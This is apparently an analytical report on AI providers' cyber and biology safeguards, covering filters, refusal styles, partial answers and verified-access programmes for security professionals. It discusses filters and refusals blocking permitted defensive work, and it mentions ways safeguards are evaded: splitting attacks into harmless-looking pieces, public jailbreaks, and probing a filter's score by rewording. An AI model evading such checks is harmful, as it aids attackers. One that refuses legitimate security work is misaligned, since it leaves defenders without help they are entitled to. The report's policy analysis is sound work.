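A more basic objection is that the content of a request can't distinguish an incident responder from an intruder, since both might ask which systems a stolen password can open. Irregular made much the same point in *Navigating Dual-Use* in 2024, writing that defenders and attackers both use basic tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic, and that only the operator's intention decides whether the result is harmful.

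The framework has this problem too. Both people get the same answer, based on whether helping everyone likely to make the request would do more good than harm. That is reasonable when a provider knows nothing about the user, but it means some honest requests will always be refused. The framework also misses attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, as the 2025 espionage group's was. Linder and colleagues accept this and say providers also need to monitor patterns across requests.

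Irregular's earlier post suggests also considering context when deciding whether to refuse, such as the user's history and how recently a flaw became public. A provider might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most organisations have already patched. This would deny attackers help when it is most valuable to them, but it would also deny defenders help in the first few days, when they most urgently need to test the flaw.

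### Narrowing a filter after launch

A provider can start with a broad filter and narrow it after release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests.

The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable could then answer many more questions about lab results and symptoms, and give clinicians more help.

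Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. An 85 per cent drop in fallbacks can therefore do little for the specialists who depend most on the model. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but it didn't publish how many were missed before and after the change.

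Cyber filters were also loosened, but only after the July classifier had made them stricter and flagged more routine coding. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, cut average cyber interventions per Claude Code session by about 60 per cent compared with "the previous Fable 5 safeguards". If that means the July version, some of the improvement may only have undone the July increase.

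With Fable 5.2 in November, blocks fell by 60 per cent in cybersecurity, about 40 per cent in biology and about 55 per cent overall, according to Pogorelec. If the total covers only those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). Rounding could change that share a good deal, but security users probably met most of the blocks that remained after the update.

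Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. People doing routine work probably see far fewer interruptions, but the safeguards still block penetration testing and exploit generation, so a penetration tester can't use Fable for the central part of her job. The pattern is similar in biology.

### How people react to different refusals

Zheng and colleagues directly tested different ways of refusing. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and had each person rate eight chatbot answers, for 3,840 ratings in all. For each question, the researchers assigned the participant a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For example, the participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions as an IT specialist, or as a hacker who wants to get past the defences.

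The answers came in five styles. Participants rated them on several scales from 1 to 7, and the paper's estimates imply these averages:

| Style | What the user gets | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | A complete answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable detail | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
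| Explained refusal | A refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | A refusal with information on a safer topic | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | A bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent, but it raised satisfaction by less than a point. Partial compliance was clearly the best of the four refusals.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that motive hardly matters compared with style. Style explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found an answer, while motive explained 0.04 per cent. But a direct refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again more among people with a harmless motive (about 3.5 points) than among those with a malicious one (about 2.5 points). Partial compliance lowered it by about 1.4 and 1.0 points respectively.

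The paper draws a different conclusion from the same model, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively. But the model puts part of the harmless group's drop in a separate term, for answers that don't suit the user's motive, and including that term reverses the conclusion. The style of refusal still matters more, since replacing a direct refusal with a partial answer would recover about two points with an honest user.

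The results may not apply well to defenders. Participants imagined a motive and had no job to finish, and only one of the 20 questions was about network security. A vague paragraph on preventing intrusions could satisfy someone pretending to be an IT specialist, but a real specialist would soon find it unhelpful.

The researchers also defined the partial answers as deliberately vague, with no statement that the model was holding anything back. This could be worse for a defender than an honest refusal, because she might spend an hour trying to make an incomplete answer work. It would probably be better to give her the safe part and say what is missing, but the experiment didn't include that style. Redirection came closest, and people rated it much lower than the partial answers, though it offered only information on a related topic.

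Providers would have to train models to give partial answers, because the nine models the researchers examined seldom gave them without prompting. The six reward models they tested, which score answers to help shape a model's behaviour during training, often ranked partial answers last among the refusals.

### Safe partial answers

OpenAI began moving in this direction before its 2026 cyber safeguards. In 2025 it described a change from "hard refusals to safe-completions", with training that focuses on the model's output (cited in Linder and colleagues). A model trained this way can accept part of a request and has to decide how much it can safely include in the answer, whereas a model trained to refuse has to decide whether the request is acceptable.

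In OpenAI's React example, the substitutes that the default GPT-5.5 offers would give a defender most of what she needs to tell whether she is exposed. But a defender who wanted to check that a patch worked would still have to find the exploit elsewhere.

The maintainer would be in a similar position. A partial answer could explain the flaw and propose a patch without including the malformed file. That would be enough if she already believed the email, but she wanted the file to check whether the email was right. If the flaw doesn't exist, a confident explanation of it would waste her time.

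The benchmark by Saebo and colleagues doesn't measure how well OpenAI's training works, because filters caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals.

Anthropic has applied the same idea to a whole product, its code-scanning tool Claude Security. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, than when they can steer the model themselves. Pogorelec reports that enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Mentioning this option in Fable's refusals could help a company's security team, but the maintainer of a free library probably doesn't have an enterprise contract.

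### Comparing four designs

| Design | Benefit to a defender | What an attacker learns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | A quick, clear answer, so she can turn to another tool | That this wording failed | Stopped attack tasks in Anthropic's test; the lowest ratings in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues |
| Visible fallback | Possibly a usable answer, and notice that a weaker model wrote it | That the filter triggered, plus whatever the weaker model provides | Small losses on coding tests, near-zero scores on some security tests |
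| Partial answer | An explanation, patch or detection rule | The safe part, and perhaps where the boundary lies | The best-rated refusal style, but not tested on security staff |
| Reasoned refusal with appeal | A reason, and a chance to correct a mistake | More about the rule, plus a second attempt through the appeal | Reasons improved ratings; the experiment had no appeals |

The security evidence for a hard block comes from a test that Anthropic ran on Fable 5 with fallback turned off. According to The Hacker News, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on tasks such as surveying a network and moving through it. The test didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner separately tried 30 public jailbreaks (techniques for evading safeguards), and Fable didn't comply with any harmful request made in a single message.

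These results don't show that a hard block is safer than a fallback, because the same classifiers trigger in both designs. Any difference in safety depends on whether the fallback model answers the dangerous requests. An attacker gains little if it refuses them too. If it answers them, the provider has to decide whether a weaker model's help is an acceptable risk.

If a refusal is visible, attackers know when to try again, so by Anthropic's account its filter has to be broader. But after the dispute over Fable's hidden limits, the company told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why", according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. For defenders, the disclosure seems worth some extra false positives, since they can't work around a block they don't know about.

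A provider can explain a refusal without revealing everything. If the maintainer read in the notice that Fable doesn't write files that trigger flaws but can explain the flaw or draft a patch, she would know what to do next. An attacker would learn little beyond what is already in the company's published categories. Showing the filter's danger score would be much riskier and would hardly help defenders. An attacker could change a few words at a time and see whether the score fell.

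### Reporting mistakes and appealing

Reporting a false positive helps the company improve the filter, usually for later users, while a user who appeals is asking the company to reverse a decision that affects them. In its August biology announcement, Anthropic invited users to keep sending feedback. OpenAI lets API customers appeal when they lose access to a model.

Reviewers would have to decide appeals of single blocked requests quickly, because an incident responder with an intruder in her network can't wait days. But fast human review would be expensive. In the invented filter example earlier, the wider margin blocked 3,055 harmless requests out of every 10,000. If users appealed one in ten of those blocks and each review took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 51 hours, not counting appeals from attackers.

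Reviewing a project once would be more practical. A consultant could describe a three-week test and, if the reviewer agreed, work without further appeals until it ended. This is close to verified access, except that the permission would cover only one job. Irregular suggests that a provider could also allow some uncertain requests provisionally and review the pattern of use later. Defenders would wait less, but the provider might discover an attack only after helping with it.

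Client confidentiality can hinder reports and appeals, as it does public complaints. A reporting form could let a penetration tester name the type of task and the category of block without attaching the conversation. The company would learn less from each report, but it might hear from people who otherwise wouldn't report.

To estimate what share of blocks are mistakes, companies would have to review a random sample of all blocks, including those that nobody appealed. If 40 of 100 appeals succeed, the share of mistaken blocks could still be higher or lower than 40 per cent, because people who know they were breaking the rules are less likely to appeal, and many honest users won't bother.

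### Whether better refusals keep customers

No published study shows that any of these designs makes security users less likely to leave. Irregular says overly strict policies "drive away valuable customers", but gives no data. Zheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use a chatbot again, which is a much easier question than whether to cancel a subscription that a whole team relies on.

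Some second-hand evidence suggests that interventions affect what customers want. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models. Axios doesn't report how many of his users do security work, and Perla doesn't say whether any users returned to Claude after Anthropic narrowed its filters.

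The release of Fable 5.2 won't settle the question either, because Anthropic also made the model up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1 and cut its base price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for).

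## Verified access for security professionals

Verified access gives an AI company evidence about who is sending a request, which the text of the request alone can't provide. Anthropic offers it through the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI offers it through Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of its Daybreak range of security products.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 20 unverified people who ask for a certain exploit is an attacker, but only 1 in 2,000 verified people is. Suppose also that helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as helping a defender does good. If the company answers 2,000 unverified requests, it helps 1,900 defenders and 100 attackers, and does about five times as much harm as good. If it answers 2,000 verified requests, it helps 1,999 defenders and one attacker, and does about 20 times as much good as harm. The company should therefore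 refuse the unverified group and help the verified one, even though both sent the same request.

The 2025 espionage group falsely claimed to be a security firm without having to prove it. Under today's rules, it would have needed a registered business and a person willing to show identification. A state-backed group could probably arrange both, or steal the login of someone who had already passed the checks. Both companies therefore also set rules for account security. In May, OpenAI said that individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June.

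### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, as the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking and validating flaws | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit and attack-tool development | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
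| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

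Applicants for Defense Access show a government photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants have to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting API keys in this tier. Teams will have to rebuild any scripts that rely on stored keys.

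Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and proof of expertise. An in-house team can offer professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report, along with evidence such as a current security certificate for the whole organisation. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and asks what the applicant can't do under the Red Team tier.

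Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work.

Approval initially covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that uses Claude to do security work for customers needs separate approval for each service, and its staff must review everything customers receive. Companies can also apply to sell defensive products built on Claude, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt. It may remove members who serve customers without approval.

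### OpenAI's Daybreak

In August, OpenAI expanded its February pilot with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. Blue covers roughly the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access. Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and requires separate approval and stronger verification.

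The two companies differ most in which models a newly approved defender gets. OpenAI loosens the safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but not on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red approval. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra also keep their standard safeguards unless the Blue user belongs to an organisation with Red approval. In the test by Saebo and colleagues, those three models refused every low-risk proof of concept, so Blue approval alone probably wouldn't get the maintainer her malformed image file from any of them.

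Every organisation with Red approval can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised security models. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, and customers must list the network addresses from which they will use it.

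| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Newest models with looser safeguards for individuals | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Limit on users | 75 or 25 in the upper tiers | None published |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero retention, which customers arrange separately |
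| Client work | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |
| Target wait | Published for most applications | None published |

Individuals seem to get more from Anthropic if they accept data retention. A company that can't let a provider store its data may find OpenAI easier, because it can use even GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention in a project where it has set up Private Safety Processing.

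### Work that the rules allow but the filter stops

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't prohibit security research on systems that the user owns or operates, testing with the owner's permission, or authorised bug bounty work. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Cornelißen points out that the filter, rather than the policy, stops a developer from testing his own product, because it can't determine who owns the code.

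Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy, writing that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". That is fairer than the error message a red-team blogger received in April, which said his request appeared to break the policy. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic also added warnings to its list of possible penalties. This may reassure professionals who have worried about losing their accounts, but their blocked requests still go unanswered.

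She also has to be careful about how she tries to get it, because the policy forbids users to bypass safeguards intentionally without Anthropic's permission. A single honest rewording seems unlikely to count as a bypass, but dozens of attempts might. In a May notice, OpenAI even invited users to rephrase a request if the flag seemed wrong.

Cornelißen advises developers to explain that the project is their own and that they want to defend it. This is sensible when dealing with a person, but such context made Opus 5.5 less helpful in the test by Saebo and colleagues. Developers would probably do better to submit that information through the verification programme, where someone can check it.

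### A developer checking his own product

A developer doesn't need approval to use Claude to search for flaws in the source code of software his company sells, or to patch known flaws. The filter may still stop him by mistake, as it seems to have done with Herman Õunapuu's one-line fix. He may need Defense Access if he wants Claude to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

A developer who works through a company account can't submit the application himself. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and an owner or admin must submit it. After approval, everyone on a Team plan gets access automatically, but on an Enterprise plan an admin has to assign it to the right people. OpenAI lets any employee start an application, but an admin must approve and submit it. The developer then has to switch Daybreak on before making a request, because it is off by default.

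He can therefore probably get access from both companies, though persuading his own employer may take the longest. Anthropic says the tier is for security teams and other staff who "regularly do security work", so his case might be weaker if he checks his code only once a year.

### A bug hunter without public credentials

An independent bug hunter with no certifications or published findings can also apply for Defense Access. Anthropic names bug bounty hunters among the individuals it accepts, and this tier doesn't require professional credentials. Evidence that Anthropic can check independently would speed up her review. Her bounty work counts as internal use as long as she does it independently and follows the programme's rules, so she needs no further approval for it. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, she can use Mythos only by buying usage credits.

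Open-source maintainers can apply for the same tier. If the library maintainer applied on Monday and Anthropic met its target, she could have access on Wednesday. Defense Access covers checking whether a reported flaw is real, so a file that only crashes the library should fall within it. Her second question, about how much control the flaw gives an attacker, could be harder to place, because Defense Access includes validating flaws while the Red Team tier covers exploit development. A demonstration that runs code on the victim's machine could reasonably count as either.

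This boundary matters more to the bug hunter, because some bounties pay more for a working exploit. She can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. She could register a company, but a small firm without a recognised proof has to be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. A recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, which publicly acknowledges the firm in the catalogue of known flaws, is one such proof. Finding a flaw that earns this credit might be her quickest route to access, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to everyone who meets its criteria.

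The older programme may have suited her better in this respect. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to the software company Fintable on 2 September, lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. A newcomer who applies as an individual today gets a stronger model but seems to be allowed to do less attack work. According to Anthropic, people who joined before the relaunch keep their access under the old terms.

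At OpenAI, she can apply for Blue if she is at least 18. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, although it says a few people may have access as an exception.

### A small testing firm

A firm with three penetration testers needs Red Team Access for its main work. If it has a recent CVE credit or a recognised testing accreditation in its own name, that is enough proof of expertise. Otherwise Anthropic asks for all of the following:

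- business registration at least a year old
- public information about the firm's testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Once Anthropic has approved the firm for a tier, the firm can apply for the approval it needs to use Claude for clients, which usually takes about another week. It therefore can't realistically start a client's penetration test until about three weeks after it first applies, and probably later, because demand is delaying Red Team reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access in the meantime, it could have approval for defensive client work, such as incident response, after about nine days.

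A firm that opened eight months ago and has no recognised proof would have to wait at least four more months, however skilled its testers are. Even an established firm might struggle with the security requirements. For example, a firm of three people who work on their own laptops would need company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks before it could apply.

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this firm. They allow Daybreak users to test systems they don't own with explicit permission, which a penetration tester gets from her client. But they limit Daybreak to internal use and exclude "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that covers managed services and customer engagements, so the firm should probably apply to that programme or get a written answer from OpenAI before it starts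 a client's test.

### Objections to identity checks and data retention

Herman Õunapuu's November post on techtipsy contains the fullest complaint about the current application process. He resents the ID requirement and doubts that the company can keep his documents from leaking.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* addresses some of these concerns. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on identity data. Its contract also limits what Persona can do with the data. These terms reduce the ways the images could be misused, but they can't rule out a break-in at Persona. People who refuse on principle to show ID also remain outside the programme.

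Cornelißen recommends applying as an organisation instead of relying on individual employees' documents. Most staff would then not have to submit their own, but the person who applies still has to show a photo ID.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggested that users might respond to the checks by moving elsewhere. Õunapuu finished his fix with an open-weight model, but the filter had stopped him before anyone asked for his ID.

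Õunapuu also complains that members lose any exemption from data retention. He is right about many customers, but those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. That exception applies only to internal use, so it may not help a consultant whose client forbids outside storage of its data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option isn't generally available yet.

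The retention requirement is older than the October relaunch. In July, Anthropic told API customers with zero retention to set up a separate workspace that kept data. Anthropic probably could not drop the requirement entirely, because without records it would be much less likely to notice an attack split into innocent-looking requests.

### Delay in an emergency

An incident responder with an intruder in the network may not be able to wait two days for access. When Hugging Face ran into blocks in July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. The target for new applications rose to seven business days at the October relaunch, according to Anthropic's help page from that month. By 21 November it was back to two days for Defense Access. Õunapuu's complaint about waiting "multiple business days" is fair under either target.

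Approved users may still have to wait, since Anthropic says that Mythos becomes available through outside cloud providers about five business days after approval. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page offers a faster route for a live incident. However, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that after attacks on American water systems, the company offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits.

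That is little help to a company whose break-in doesn't make the news. WWT's advice to get verified before an incident therefore seems sound, as long as the team also checks that its access works. An organisation that hasn't thought about this before an attack will probably still find it quicker to use an open-weight model.

### Who gets left out

In June, Axios reported that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. The October relaunch addressed much of the concern about unequal access by giving individuals in the Defense tier the same Mythos models that large companies use.

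The concern still applies to the upper tiers. Project Glasswing started with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations, and its members moved straight to Specialized Access. A new testing firm has to earn access to the tier below. If clients start to expect tests done with Mythos, established firms will have an advantage that has little to do with their staff's skill.

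Some applicants may be ineligible however strong their credentials are. Anthropic said in October that it considers an organisation's legal environment, including whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about where the capability might end up are reasonable, but they mean that an honest professional could be turned away because of her country or her clients.

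People outside the programme can still benefit indirectly. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos into their products, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. A newcomer might get useful results from either, but wouldn't learn to use the model as an approved tester does.

### Blocks that continue after approval

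The industry complaints that InternetUA reported in July, about models refusing even verified users, predate the relaunch, as does the case of the Codex subscriber who reported being rerouted in February despite verifying their identity. But both companies still warn approved users to expect some blocks. Anthropic says this will happen while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red.

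Some of these blocks result from account setup. A tester may have signed in to the wrong organisation, or her admin may not have turned on her access. At Anthropic, every admin counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and an API organisation that exceeds its limit loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within it. Members who use Fable will presumably still encounter its filters, since the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet.

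Other blocks occur because the tier does not cover the work. In September, Anthropic told Fintable that it would continue to block work on command-and-control infrastructure, the systems an intruder uses to control compromised machines. Red teams also build these systems when they imitate attackers. The new Red Team tier covers attack-tool development, which may include building them.

Members could report real false positives through a form in September, and OpenAI asks users to send support the exact message and a redacted description of the task. Neither company promises to answer within a set time.

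### Enrolment, approvals and refusal rates

OpenAI says that by September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure, though its backlog of Red Team applications suggests demand is high. Neither company publishes an approval rate, so applicants can't tell whether most people like them are approved.

The closest thing to a comparison of refusals before and after approval is OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-5.6 Cyber, which Red organisations can use. It completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. The test compares two models on requests that OpenAI chose, presumably because they were the kind that its standard safeguards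 block, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary Blue user still gets refused. OpenAI could measure that by sending the same everyday defensive requests to GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak off and then on.

Some companies that have joined Anthropic's programme advertise their membership. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* presents membership as an improvement to the company's attack-testing product, and Cycode made a similar announcement. These marketing announcements confirm that Anthropic approves some security vendors, but a vendor that Anthropic turned down would have no reason to publicise the rejection.

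Verification could help a provider keep customers who would otherwise take blocked work elsewhere, but it doesn't stop them from using other providers too. One blogger, whose post was republished on bubbles.town, had already enrolled in OpenAI's programme when he applied to Anthropic's.
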